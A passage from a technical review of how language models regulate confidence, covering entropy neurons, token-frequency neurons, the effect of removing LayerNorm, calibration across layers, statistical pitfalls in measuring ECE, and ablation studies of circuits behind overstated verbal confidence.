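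Copying develops before suppression, which fits one of McDougall and colleagues' theories, that negative heads form to restrain crude copying by earlier heads. Dahiya and Blondin did not establish why copying comes first. The 2025 study *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* complicates the theory by describing a suppressing head that works in parallel with the copying head and so can't respond to its output.

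*Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) argues that ablating components one at a time can't capture the effect of a backup or copy-suppressing head, however precise each measurement is, because that effect depends on what other heads have written. The smallest extension is to ablate pairs as well. GPT-2 Small has 10,296 pairs of heads, so testing each pair separately would take about 70 times as many ablations as testing each head.

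## Neurons that change confidence and leave the answer alone

Some neurons control a model's confidence through LayerNorm's rescaling of the residual stream, which also partly compensates for an ablated attention head. These "entropy neurons" are in the last MLP layer. They flatten or sharpen the whole output distribution but usually leave the top-ranked token unchanged. Earlier researchers had noticed them in GPT-2 models, and Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*.

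### How an entropy neuron flattens the output

The last step before the softmax is the unembedding, a matrix that in GPT-2 Small turns the 768 numbers of the final residual stream into 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues used a singular value decomposition to rank 768 directions in the residual stream by how strongly each one affects the logits. The effect drops almost to zero around the 755th direction, and entropy neurons write almost entirely into the remaining directions, of which there are about a dozen.

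Their output still matters because the final LayerNorm comes before the unembedding:

1. The neuron adds a large vector to the residual stream, in directions that the unembedding nearly ignores.
2. The stream becomes longer, although the part that determines the logits has not changed.
3. LayerNorm divides the whole stream by its overall size, which shrinks the part that determines the logits.
4. The logits move closer together, and the softmax produces a flatter distribution.

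Suppose the part that determines the logits has length 40 and the ignored part has length 30. The two are at right angles, so the total length is 50. If a neuron raises the ignored part to 42, the total rises to 58, and every logit shrinks to 50/58, or 86 per cent, of its value. A logit difference of 3.5 between two names becomes 3.0, and the right name goes from 33 times as likely as the wrong one to 20 times. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.16 would do the same. In GPT-2 the match is nearly exact, but LayerNorm adds a learned offset after dividing, and this offset doesn't shrink.

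To find such neurons, Stolfo and colleagues looked for large output weights that add nearly the same amount to every logit, which leaves the softmax almost unchanged. Training penalizes large weights, so weights that stay large probably improve the model's predictions in some other way. They selected six neurons in GPT-2 Small and found similar ones in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA-2 7B.

### Holding the normalization fixed

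If this account is right, an entropy neuron should lose most of its effect when LayerNorm's divisor is held fixed. Stolfo and colleagues tested this by mean-ablating each neuron twice on 25,600 tokens of web text. The first time, LayerNorm recomputed its divisor, and the average absolute change in log loss measured the neuron's total effect. The second time, they kept the divisor from the unablated run, and the same average measured its direct effect. One minus the ratio of direct to total effect is roughly the share of the effect that passes through the normalization.

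For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, the total and direct effects hardly differed. For the strongest entropy neurons, about 80 per cent of the effect depended on LayerNorm's rescaling in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA-2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 per cent did in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. The rest of the effect may change how tokens rank.

Stolfo and colleagues also mean-ablated the final-layer neurons of LLaMA-2 7B across 4,000 tokens. They recorded how much the entropy of the output changed and how often the top token changed. The largest average changes in entropy, around 0.03, came from neurons that work through the normalization and rarely changed the top token. Across all the neurons tested, the share of changed predictions did not go much above 1.5 per cent, so scoring these ablations by accuracy would have shown almost no effect.

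Some standard interpretability methods would also miss entropy neurons. Researchers often treat LayerNorm's divisor as fixed so that they can add up each component's contribution to the logits, but this removes the path that entropy neurons use. It also introduces errors into estimates for other components. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared such estimates with the actual direct effects of GPT-2 Small's attention heads on the correct token's logit, and found that the average error was 49 per cent of the average effect.

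### Hedging on ordinary and repeated text

The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small, number 2378 in the last layer, lowers the model's confidence when active. When Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its average value, log loss fell slightly on tokens the model had predicted correctly and rose on tokens where it had been confidently wrong. In one text containing the words "Skin Peeling and Mes", the model wrongly predicted "otherapy", and the neuron's activity reduced the resulting loss.

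The pattern they describe as hedging doesn't by itself show that the neuron detects likely mistakes. Lowering the temperature on every prompt would also reduce the loss on correct predictions and increase it on wrong ones. To show that the neuron detects likely mistakes, one would have to find that it lowers confidence more on wrong predictions than on equally confident correct ones.

Stolfo and colleagues found better evidence that the neuron responds to context. They repeated 100 tokens of text so that the model could copy the second half from the first. Log loss and entropy both fell sharply in the second half, while the neuron became much more active. Holding its activation at the first-half average cut the remaining entropy by up to 70 per cent. In natural text with repeated six-token phrases, the cut was up to 20 per cent. Without this neuron, the model would be far more certain that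 the repetition would continue.

### Token-frequency neurons

A model with no useful information about the context can still predict common words more often than rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that move the output toward or away from the token frequencies in the training text. These token-frequency neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency.

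To measure this, they computed the KL divergence from a baseline, the token-frequency distribution, to the model's output. This divergence measures how far a single model's output is from the baseline, whereas the KL divergences in earlier sections compare a clean model with an ablated one. Its value therefore has to be compared before and after the ablation. In Pythia-410M, over 10,000 tokens, it had a correlation of −0.63 with entropy, so the model's output tended to be closer to the baseline when the model was less confident.

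Flattening the output distribution also changes this divergence, so a change in it isn't enough to identify a token-frequency neuron. In GPT-2 Small, entropy neurons changed it more than token-frequency neurons did. Stolfo and colleagues therefore adapted their earlier test by ablating a neuron while holding fixed the part of the logits that follows token frequency, then measuring how much of the effect on log loss disappeared. For the strongest token-frequency neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1B, about 60 per cent of the effect disappeared.

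One of these neurons in Pythia-410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, which unexpectedly brings the output closer to the baseline. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants. Since a neuron of this kind shifts different logits by different amounts, it can also change which token ranks first.

### Removing LayerNorm from the model

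Baroni and colleagues ran a stronger test by fine-tuning GPT-2 models to work without LayerNorm's variable divisor. They replaced the divisor with a fixed average in one place at a time and trained the model briefly after each change. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy for the same number of steps with LayerNorm intact. In GPT-2 Medium, the same three entropy neurons stood out in the original model, the control and the version without LayerNorm.

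They then mean-ablated these neurons on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating all three lowered entropy by over 3 per cent and changed log loss by only 0.1 per cent. The effects were smaller in the control, so fine-tuning alone weakens the neurons somewhat. In the model without LayerNorm, neither measure changed, even though the neurons still had large weights and wrote mostly into the ignored directions. This is good evidence that the neurons need the normalization to have any effect.

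Log loss changes so little because a model's temperature is usually close to the value that minimizes it. Suppose an ablation multiplies all logits by 1 + δ, where δ is small, and let V be the average variance of the logits under the model's own probabilities. Then, approximately:

- entropy falls by Vδ,
- KL divergence from clean to ablated is ½Vδ²,
- log loss also rises by ½Vδ², if the clean model's temperature was already the best one.

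The rise in log loss is thus δ/2 times the fall in entropy. In GPT-2 Medium, log loss rose by roughly 0.003 nats and entropy fell by roughly 0.09 nats. A uniform 6 per cent increase in the logits would produce this ratio. On this estimate, the KL divergence would also be about 0.003 nats. That is about a twentieth of the 0.0575 threshold that ACDC used on the indirect-object task, so a circuit search with a similar threshold could discard a component with this effect.

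Removing LayerNorm also made the models less well calibrated:

| | Entropy (nats) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, original | 2.86 | 0.019 |
| GPT-2 Medium, without LayerNorm | 2.53 | 0.034 |
| GPT-2 XL, original | 2.396 | 0.022 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned control | 2.358 | 0.022 |
| GPT-2 XL, without LayerNorm | 2.381 | 0.025 |

(The paper prints the first ECE as 0.0019, but its confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020 suggests that 0.019 is meant.)

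We can't attribute the whole rise in ECE to the disabled neurons. Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three neurons in the fine-tuned control of GPT-2 Small, which brought its entropy to about 2.785, matching the version without LayerNorm. But the two models' log losses still differed by about 0.06 nats, so removing LayerNorm must do other damage.

GPT-2 XL may be an exception to the pattern. Baroni and colleagues write that ablating its top three entropy neurons increased confidence "rather than" decreasing it. But entropy fell in GPT-2 Medium, so ablation increased confidence there too. Either the wording is wrong and ablation decreased confidence in GPT-2 XL, or GPT-2 XL is not an exception.

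### How confidence changes through the layers

Confidence also changes outside the final MLP layer. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, measured accuracy and ECE at each layer of four open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. After each layer, they passed the residual stream directly to the final LayerNorm and the unembedding to see what the model would answer if it stopped there.

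In Phi-2, whose last layer is number 31, accuracy stayed near the chance level of 25 per cent until about layer 22 and levelled off around layer 26. ECE kept rising until about layer 28, then fell over the last three layers, while accuracy hardly changed. Phi-2 thus became overconfident after its answers had settled, and the last layers partly corrected this. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B showed similar patterns. The pattern was less clear on reasoning tasks, where accuracy rose more gradually.

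Joshi and colleagues then looked for a direction in the residual stream that might account for the correction. They took the change that each of the last three layers made to the stream, scaled the changes to the same length, and averaged them. Adding a small multiple of this vector to the stream lowered ECE without harming accuracy. A direction computed from MMLU's humanities questions also worked on other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but the direction found in Phi-2 did not transfer to Mistral or Llama-2.

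This shows that calibration can improve while the answers stay the same, but not that Phi-2 has a dedicated mechanism for calibration. The vector is an average of everything the last three layers do, and adding it may simply act like raising the temperature. Fitting a single temperature to the same model would show whether the direction does anything more, and adding random vectors of the same length would show whether the choice of direction matters.

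The direction does not lie mainly among those that the unembedding ignores, so it probably works differently from entropy neurons. Joshi and colleagues also removed the weakest 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the unembedding's directions. Accuracy stayed about the same, and ECE improved slightly in some cases and worsened slightly in others. They take this as a sign that these directions play only a supporting role in calibration. But the experiment leaves the entropy neurons' main path intact, because the neurons still increase the norm of the residual stream and LayerNorm still divides by that larger norm before the model applies the altered unembedding. The small change in ECE is therefore weak evidence against a large role for entropy neurons in Phi-2.

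### Recognizing a change in confidence

Accuracy doesn't change when an ablation only rescales the logits, and the logit difference can be misleading. In the example above, the difference fell from 3.5 to 3.0, which could look like a partial loss of the ability to choose between the names, although the model still favored the same name.

KL divergence detects a change in confidence but can't distinguish it from a change in answers. A mean divergence of 0.003 nats could come from a slight sharpening of the distribution on every prompt. It could also come from the ablated model switching answers on about one prompt in 950, as confidently as the model did under ablation D on the easy questions in the worked example.

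Entropy shows the direction of the change in confidence, but you need ECE to tell whether calibration improved. For example, the fine-tuned control of GPT-2 XL had lower entropy than the original model but the same ECE. Stolfo and colleagues relied on entropy, log loss and distance from the token-frequency baseline, and acknowledge that entropy and this distance are only rough proxies for confidence.

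Splitting the Brier score into its three parts would help answer the open question about hedging, as it would for head 10.7. If neuron 2378 lowers confidence mainly on predictions that are likely to be wrong, ablating it should worsen both resolution and calibration.

### Does such a neuron belong to the circuit?

Whether an entropy neuron belongs in a circuit depends on the task the circuit is supposed to carry out. If the task is to name the right person in a sentence, the neuron contributes almost nothing, and including it would make the circuit larger without explaining how the model finds the name. If the task is to reproduce the model's probabilities, a circuit without the neuron is incomplete. Removing the neuron would also change the text written by a model that samples from its probabilities, but not by one that always outputs its top token.

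One argument for including the neuron is that the components that perform a task can control it. In the experiment with repeated text, the copying depends on "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. When Stolfo and colleagues switched off the main induction head by making it attend only to the first token, the average activation of neuron 2378 fell from about 9 to about 4. The components that do the copying therefore affect the neuron, which is a good reason to keep it when tracing their effects to the output.

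The argument against is that the neuron doesn't seem to use what those heads copy. When Stolfo and colleagues replaced the main induction head's output with its average over the repeated half, which removes most information about the specific token, the neuron's activation fell only to about 8. The neuron appears to respond to a general signal that the text is repeating. It was also active in the "Skin Peeling" example, so it probably serves many tasks, like the MLP layers that Li and Subramani found in circuits for unrelated tasks.

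It seems best to report such neurons separately, as components that set the model's confidence in an answer that other components determine. Researchers can check this division by applying the single-temperature test from the worked example to the circuit without the neuron. If adjusting the temperature removes most of the KL divergence from the full model, the circuit was missing little more than an overall level of confidence. If much of the divergence remains, the neuron's response to individual prompts may matter, or the circuit may lack something else. Any explanation of the model's probabilities would have to account for this remaining divergence.

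## Layer-0 heads in GPT-2 Medium and a small fall in calibration error

Entropy neurons lower a model's confidence from its last MLP layer. An independent researcher claims that three attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Medium also lower confidence, and that the model answers better and is better calibrated without them. The claim appears in *Layer-0 Suppressors Ground Hallucination Inevitability* (2025), a Zenodo preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The preprint reports the ECE before and after the ablation, which McDougall and colleagues did not measure for head 10.7. But the reported change is small, and chance alone can produce one as large on a small set of prompts.

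### The reported effects

According to the first version of the preprint, the author set the outputs of three of the 16 heads in layer 0 (0:2, 0:4 and 0:7) to zero. The author then tested the model on four sets of prompts covering facts, negation, counterfactual statements and logic. The logit difference rose by 0.40 to 0.85, which multiplies the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by 1.5 to 2.3. ECE fell from 0.122 to 0.091, and the Brier score and log loss also improved. Entropy fell by 2.4 to 3.8 nats.

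The author concludes that these heads make the model hedge by spreading its probability over many tokens instead of concentrating it on the factual answer. On this account, the heads create a "hedging attractor" that later layers only partly undo. The author connects this to an argument by Kalai and colleagues that calibrated language models must sometimes hallucinate, or produce false statements. Mistral-7B has a similar pair of heads in its first layer, 0:22 and 0:23, and another head that opposes them on logic prompts.

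In a further test using path patching, which replaces a component's output along one route through the model and leaves the other routes alone, about 67 per cent of head 0:2's effect passed through a route from layer 0 to the residual stream at layer 11. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, so everything head 0:2 does has to pass through the residual stream at layer 11 to reach the output. Replacing the whole stream there would reproduce 100 per cent of the effect of any layer-0 head. The 67 per cent must therefore refer to something narrower, such as the stream at one token position. The figure also describes only where the effect travels, so it can't show whether the effect is hedging or damage.

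The random controls are better evidence. Entropy fell more than it did for randomly chosen layer-0 heads (p < 0.02), and the author places the three heads beyond the 99th percentile of the random baselines, so zeroing three arbitrary heads in the layer is unlikely to have the same effect. But layer 0 has 560 possible sets of three heads, and the best of 560 is always beyond the 99th percentile, even if the sets differ only by chance. If the author chose the heads for their effect on the same prompts, the percentile adds little evidence. Choosing them on half the prompts and testing them on the other half would avoid this problem.

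### Which answers the confidence covers

The abstract does not give the number of prompts, the number of bins or the set of answers over which the author measured confidence. It does not report accuracy or KL divergence, or mention mean ablation. It gives one pair of ECE values for four sets of prompts, and it is unclear whether these values combine all four.

The conclusion may depend on which answers each measure covers. A 3.8-nat fall in entropy requires at least 45 options, so the entropy must cover much or all of the vocabulary. The ECE, Brier score and log loss might cover only the right answer and the chosen wrong one. Suppose the clean model gives these two answers probabilities of 0.06 and 0.03, and the ablated model gives them 0.004 and 0.001 because it now puts most of its probability on some irrelevant token. The logit difference rises by 0.69, which is within the reported range.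 Log loss over the two answers falls from 0.41 to 0.22, but over the whole vocabulary it rises from 2.8 to 5.5. The improvement in the reported log loss therefore rules out damage of this kind, on average, only if that loss covers the whole vocabulary.

### How much ECE arises by chance

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 prompts, which fall evenly into ten bins, and its true accuracy is close to one half in every bin. Its true calibration error is zero, but the measured ECE will average about 0.12:

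1. Each bin has ten answers. The share that are right varies by chance around 0.5, with a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 / 10, or 0.025, and a standard deviation of 0.158.
2. For a normal distribution, the average distance from the mean is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. That gives 0.126. The exact figure for ten answers is 0.123.
3. The ECE averages the absolute gaps, so a bin that is too high can't cancel one that is too low. The expected ECE is therefore 0.123 as well.

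The clean model's reported ECE was 0.122. If it was measured on about 100 prompts like these, it would not be evidence of miscalibration, and the ECE would vary from one set of prompts to another with a standard deviation of 0.031, equal to the reported fall.

Accuracy near one half in every bin gives close to the highest expected ECE from chance alone. If confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across bins of equal width, a calibrated model is right about 5 per cent of the time in the lowest bin and 95 per cent in the highest. Accuracy varies less by chance in these extreme bins, so the expected ECE is lower, at about 0.10.

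In the worst case, the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model is roughly 0.4 times the square root of the number of bins divided by the number of prompts:

| Prompts | 10 bins | 15 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.126 | 0.155 |
| 400 | 0.063 | 0.077 |
| 1,000 | 0.040 | 0.049 |
| 10,000 | 0.013 | 0.015 |

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) showed the problem by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They took the distribution of confidence from a real image classifier, generated outcomes for which that confidence was perfectly calibrated, and computed the ECE of 200 answers with 15 bins. Over a million repetitions, the ECE was consistently well above zero. They found that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models.

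Using the same prompts before and after an ablation cancels this bias only if the ablation leaves the spread of confidence about the same, and this one apparently made the output much sharper. For example, the calibrated model with confidence spread evenly over ten bins had an expected ECE of 0.10. If an ablation moves half its answers to a confidence of 0.05 and half to 0.95, and the model stays perfectly calibrated, its expected ECE on 100 prompts falls to 0.025. The model has become better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and its calibration has not changed.

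### Choosing bins and removing the bias

Using fewer bins reduces the error due to chance but hides real miscalibration. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that, with unlimited data, binning understates the calibration error because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel. On ImageNet images, one model's calibration error was about 0.02 when measured with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that. The measurement used 25,000 images, which was enough for many bins.

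The best number of bins therefore grows with the number of prompts. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive the number that minimizes an upper bound on the bias. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) follows their scaling by setting the number of bins to the cube root of the number of examples, rounded down, and also uses the usual 10 and 15 bins. The cube-root rule gives four bins for 100 prompts, which still leaves a chance ECE of up to 0.08.

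The placement of the bins matters too. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of answers, so no bin's accuracy is estimated from only two or three. Roelofs and colleagues found them less biased than equal-width bins for every binned estimator they tried. They would suit this case because an ablation that sharpens the output may crowd most answers into one or two equal-width bins. A researcher who uses them should state whether the clean and ablated models have separate bin edges.

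A debiased estimator subtracts the error expected from chance. This is simplest for the squared gap. If a share a of the n answers in a bin are right, an unbiased estimate of the chance variance is a(1 − a)/(n − 1), so each bin contributes

(a − confidence)² − a(1 − a)/(n − 1)

If a bin has a confidence of 0.5 and six of its ten answers are right, the squared gap is 0.010 and the correction is 0.027, so the estimate is −0.017. Negative values are necessary because they offset the bins in which chance made the gap too large, so that the average is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. Kumar and colleagues took this estimator from meteorology and showed that the number of samples it needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, rather than in proportion to it. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) gives an interval for a closely related estimate.

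The ordinary ECE uses absolute gaps and needs a different correction. Kumar and colleagues simulate new accuracies for each bin from a normal distribution, measure how much the average gap grows, and subtract that growth. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) replaces the simulation with a direct calculation.

Roelofs and colleagues also propose a method that keeps adding equal-mass bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. When they used it to choose between ways of recalibrating ten image classifiers, it picked the best one seven times, compared with three for the standard ECE. The method assumes that accuracy rises with confidence. Training gives some reason to expect this of an intact model, but less reason to expect it of a model with three heads missing.

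Another option is to hold out data. *V-ECE* (2026) uses one set of answers to learn how a model's confidence should change, then measures on other answers how much the change helps. When the error is measured by absolute gaps, the method only has to learn whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at each confidence level. Chance errors in the first set don't recur in the second, so they don't inflate the result. A badly learned correction can only lower the estimate, so the method is more likely to miss a small calibration error than to report one that doesn't exist.

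### An interval for the difference

Debiasing corrects the average but doesn't show how far a single measurement might be off. A paired bootstrap estimates that for the difference between the two models:

1. For each prompt, store the confidence and correctness of both the clean and the ablated model.
2. Draw as many prompts as there were originally, with replacement, and keep each prompt's two results together.
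3. Compute both ECEs on this sample and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat one or two thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the differences is the interval.

Pairing helps because some prompts are hard for both models, and a resample that includes more of them affects both scores. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) uses this procedure with 2,000 resamples. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) uses 1,000 to compare two ways of computing confidence in 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The difference in ECE was statistically significant in 11. In the other four, all from a benchmark with 466 usable questions, the difference was in the same direction but too uncertain to be significant, so such a comparison can need more questions than that.

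Bootstrapping the ECE keeps its bias and adds more, because resampling adds a second source of random variation. In the example with 100 prompts, the ECE of a resample would average about 0.17 instead of 0.12. Bootstrapping a debiased estimate is therefore better. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026) recommends a version of the bootstrap that corrects for bias and skew, because simple percentiles can be misleading in small samples. The Brier score and log loss are plain averages over prompts and don't have this bias, so paired intervals for them would be the easiest way to strengthen the preprint's claim.

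According to the fourth version of the preprint, the author computed bootstrap intervals over prompts, but the abstract gives none for the fall in ECE. Such an interval would account only for the variation from sampling prompts of the same kind. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) makes this point about its own intervals, which don't show how a result would change with a different family of prompts.

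### Sharper output on ordinary text

A fall in entropy of 2.4 to 3.8 nats is equivalent to cutting the number of equally likely next tokens by a factor of 11 to 45. Ablating the three strongest entropy neurons in the same model lowered entropy by only about 0.09 nats.

A fall of this size can't occur everywhere, because entropy can't go below zero and GPT-2 Medium's entropy averaged 2.86 nats on the text that Baroni and colleagues used. The clean model must therefore have had unusually high entropy, 3.8 nats or more, on at least some of these probes. This may be because the prompts were short, and many continuations are reasonable when there is little context.

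Sharper output helps if a prompt has one right answer and the model already favours it, but it can increase log loss elsewhere. Suppose the clean model gives 20 tokens a probability of 0.05 each, and an ablation raises one of them to 0.9 and splits the rest equally among the other 19. Entropy falls by 2.4 nats. If the favoured token is the right answer to a factual question, log loss falls from 3.0 to 0.1. But if the text could equally well continue with any of the 20, as often happens in the middle of a sentence, average log loss rises from 3.0 to 5.0. The ablated model has lower average log loss than the clean model only if the token it favours is right more than 44 per cent of the time.

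Ablating these heads would probably also harm predictions on ordinary text. Training reduced GPT-2's log loss on web pages, so it would be surprising if training had left three heads that made predictions worse everywhere. Head 10.7 lowers the score on the indirect-object task but improves prediction overall, and these heads may do the same. The author found that a milder intervention, steering along a direction taken from the heads, did not harm results on other probes, but those probes are a much narrower test than log loss and KL divergence on a large sample of web text.

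### Hedging, a shift in confidence or damage

The heads may detect uncertainty and respond to it. Alternatively, removing them may sharpen the model's output by the same factor on every prompt, or the zeros that replace the heads' output may disrupt later layers. All three could produce a higher logit difference and lower entropy.

Mean ablation would test for disruption. All 23 later layers of GPT-2 Medium receive layer 0's output, and they were trained with these heads' usual output present. If a head adds nearly the same vector to every prompt, zeroing it removes a constant that later layers rely on, and the effect may be large even though the head carries no information. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) reports first-layer heads whose output hardly depends on the input, and mean-ablating them raised the model's squared error only from 0.0001 to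 0.0002. In a four-layer model studied in *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026), zeroing a single layer-0 head after training raised log loss by 3.1 to 3.7 nats, and the paper cautions that mean ablation would give a more faithful estimate. If most of the effect in GPT-2 Medium disappeared under mean ablation, that would be strong evidence against the hedging account, because a constant can't respond to uncertainty.

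One could test for a uniform shift in confidence by comparing the change in logit difference on each prompt with the clean model's logit difference. Doubling every logit would raise a difference of 0.6 to 1.2, a rise within the reported range, but it would also lower a difference of −0.6 to −1.2. If the difference rose on prompts where the clean model preferred the wrong answer, sharpening alone couldn't explain the rise. The single-temperature test from the worked example would be a further check.

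If the hedging account is right, removing the heads should reduce resolution, as with neuron 2378. On ordinary text, it should also raise log loss most where the clean model was unsure, even after the researcher refits the ablated model's temperature. Joshi and colleagues found that other models correct their confidence in the last layers. This is compatible with the hedging account, because a signal written in layer 0 could still influence that correction.

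## Ablating the components behind overstated verbal confidence

Most of the experiments so far measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to its top answer. Many users see only verbalized confidence, which the model states when asked and is often too high. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) searched for the components that raise verbalized confidence in two open models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ablating ten of Llama's components almost eliminated its calibration error on one set of questions. However, the Brier score suggests that the ablated model stated similarly low confidence in its right and wrong answers.

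### Finding the components that raise confidence

The model answers a question and then states its confidence in that answer as a number from 0 to 99. Zhao and colleagues kept only the questions that the model got wrong and proceeded in four steps:

1. At the last token before the stated confidence, they measured the gap between the logits of high numbers and those of low numbers. The stated number changes in jumps, but the gap changes smoothly, so it has a usable gradient, which shows how it responds to a small change inside the model.
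2. They replaced the wrong answer in the prompt with the true one and measured the gap again. They kept the questions where the gap shrank by at least a set threshold, which means that the model was more confident in its own wrong answer than in the truth.
3. They scored every edge by its contribution to the difference between the two prompts, and ranked the components accordingly.
4. They tested whether the resulting circuit was sufficient and whether it was necessary. Ablating it removed 74 to 79 per cent of the confidence signal.

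The third step uses edge attribution, which is much faster than ablating edges one at a time as ACDC does. It estimates an edge's effect by multiplying the change in its value between the two prompts by the gradient. A single gradient can give a wrong estimate if the effect levels off. Suppose an edge's value is 0 on one prompt and 2 on the other, and the gap rises one for one with the value until the value reaches 1, then stays flat. The gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, although the edge raised the gap by 1. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two values. In this example the average is 0.5, which multiplied by the change of 2 gives the correct effect of 1.

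The strongest components are MLP layers and attention heads, mostly in the middle and late layers. They differ from the components that retrieve facts. In Qwen2.5-3B, the two circuits share only three of their ten strongest components. Zhao and colleagues conclude that stated confidence comes largely from a mechanism insensitive to whether the answer is right.

The search used no questions the model had answered correctly, so it can't show whether the circuit also raises confidence in correct answers. A control in which Zhao and colleagues substituted other answers suggests that it does, because the circuit responded to whatever answer the model had committed to, largely regardless of whether that answer was correct.

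### Ablation and steering on PopQA

Zhao and colleagues then changed the outputs of the ten strongest components, either by mean ablation or by steering, which subtracts a fixed vector from each component's output. This vector is the component's average output on prompts with the wrong answer minus its average output on the same prompts with the true answer, multiplied by a strength between 0 and 1.

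One of the three test sets was PopQA, which has 14,267 factual questions, many about obscure subjects. The table gives Llama's results, with ECE computed over ten bins and the top-label Brier score from the stated confidence. The last row is for a hypothetical model that is right 20 per cent of the time and always states a confidence of 0.20.

| Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|
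| No intervention | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Mean ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| Steering, strength 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Constant confidence of 0.20 | 0 | 0.160 |

Ablation gives a better (lower) ECE than steering but a worse (higher) Brier score. Splitting the Brier score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty explains why the two measures rank the interventions differently. Both interventions act only while the model produces its confidence, so the answers don't change, which means the uncertainty term doesn't either. The difference in Brier scores must come from reliability, resolution or both.

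Steering's ECE of 0.063 implies a reliability term of at least 0.063², or 0.004, because the mean of the squared gaps can't be less than the square of the mean gap. The same calculation gives a minimum of 0.0003 for ablation. If ablation's reliability term is close to that minimum, steering is worse on reliability by about 0.004 or more. Steering's Brier score is still 0.015 lower, so its resolution must be higher by at least 0.019. This result doesn't depend on Llama's accuracy, but it is approximate because it uses ten bins.

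### How accurate was Llama?

The resolution left after ablation depends on accuracy. Llama's exact accuracy in this experiment is not available, but three indirect estimates put it near 0.20.

The first comes from a separate test, reported in *Beyond Math and Code* (2026), in which the same model got 18.5 per cent of PopQA questions right. Accuracy on such questions depends on the prompt and the marking rule, so this is only a guide. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), which introduced PopQA, counts an answer as correct if any part of it exactly matches an accepted answer.

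If the reliability term is close to zero, the Brier score can't exceed the uncertainty term, which is a(1 − a) for an accuracy of a. A score of 0.161 therefore requires an accuracy of at least about 0.20.

Temperature scaling gives a third estimate of the accuracy. Zhao and colleagues fitted a temperature to the stated confidences on half the questions, and the ECE on the other half was still 0.302. A higher temperature moves a confidence towards 0.5 but never past it. If Llama's stated confidence was mostly above 0.5, the best temperature would bring nearly all of its confidences close to 0.5. The ECE would then be about 0.5 minus the accuracy, which gives an accuracy of about 0.198.

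At an accuracy of 0.20, the ablated model's Brier score is almost exactly that of the constant forecast in the table, so its stated confidence would barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The steered model would have a resolution of at least 0.018. For comparison, a model whose confidence split its answers into two equal groups, one right 33 per cent of the time and the other 7 per cent, would have a resolution of about 0.017.

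This conclusion is sensitive to the estimate of Llama's accuracy. If the accuracy were 0.25, the uncertainty term would be 0.1875 and the ablated model would have a resolution of about 0.027. Small differences in confidence could also remain within a single bin. If the ablated model stated 28 for answers that were likely to be right and 21 for the others, ECE and the Brier score would barely reflect this difference, but the stated confidences would still rank the answers usefully.

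### Two readings of the same fall in ECE

Zhao and colleagues see the fall in ECE as further causal evidence for the circuit. They say mean ablation works very well where a few components carry most of the overconfidence signal, but is brittle elsewhere. They prefer steering because it removes only the overconfidence direction and keeps information specific to each question, and the Brier scores support that preference.

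The fall in ECE is good evidence that these components raise stated confidence, but weaker evidence that they raise it on wrong answers in particular. Llama gets about four in five PopQA questions wrong, so anything that lowers its stated confidence to around 0.2 will nearly eliminate the ECE, even if confidence falls as much on right answers as on wrong ones.

Steering at a strength of 0.8 went too far in Qwen, apparently pushing its stated confidence to zero on almost every PopQA question. A model that states zero confidence in every answer gets an ECE and a Brier score equal to its accuracy. Qwen's accuracy on PopQA was about 17 per cent, and it scored 0.170 on both measures. ECE still fell by about two thirds, from 0.49.

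Ablation did much less for Llama on the other two test sets, the MMLU benchmark and NQOpen, a set of questions from Google searches:

| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU, ECE | MMLU, Brier | NQOpen, ECE | NQOpen, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.171 | 0.265 | 0.507 | 0.453 |
| Mean ablation | 0.166 | 0.269 | 0.245 | 0.273 |
| Steering, strength 0.6 | 0.087 | 0.242 | 0.088 | 0.199 |
| Steering, strength 0.8 | 0.074 | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.210 |

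On MMLU, ablation cut ECE by only 3.1 per cent and made the Brier score slightly worse. Llama's Brier score was above 0.25 both before and after the ablation. A constant confidence equal to the accuracy never scores above 0.25, so Llama's stated confidence was less useful than a constant in both cases.

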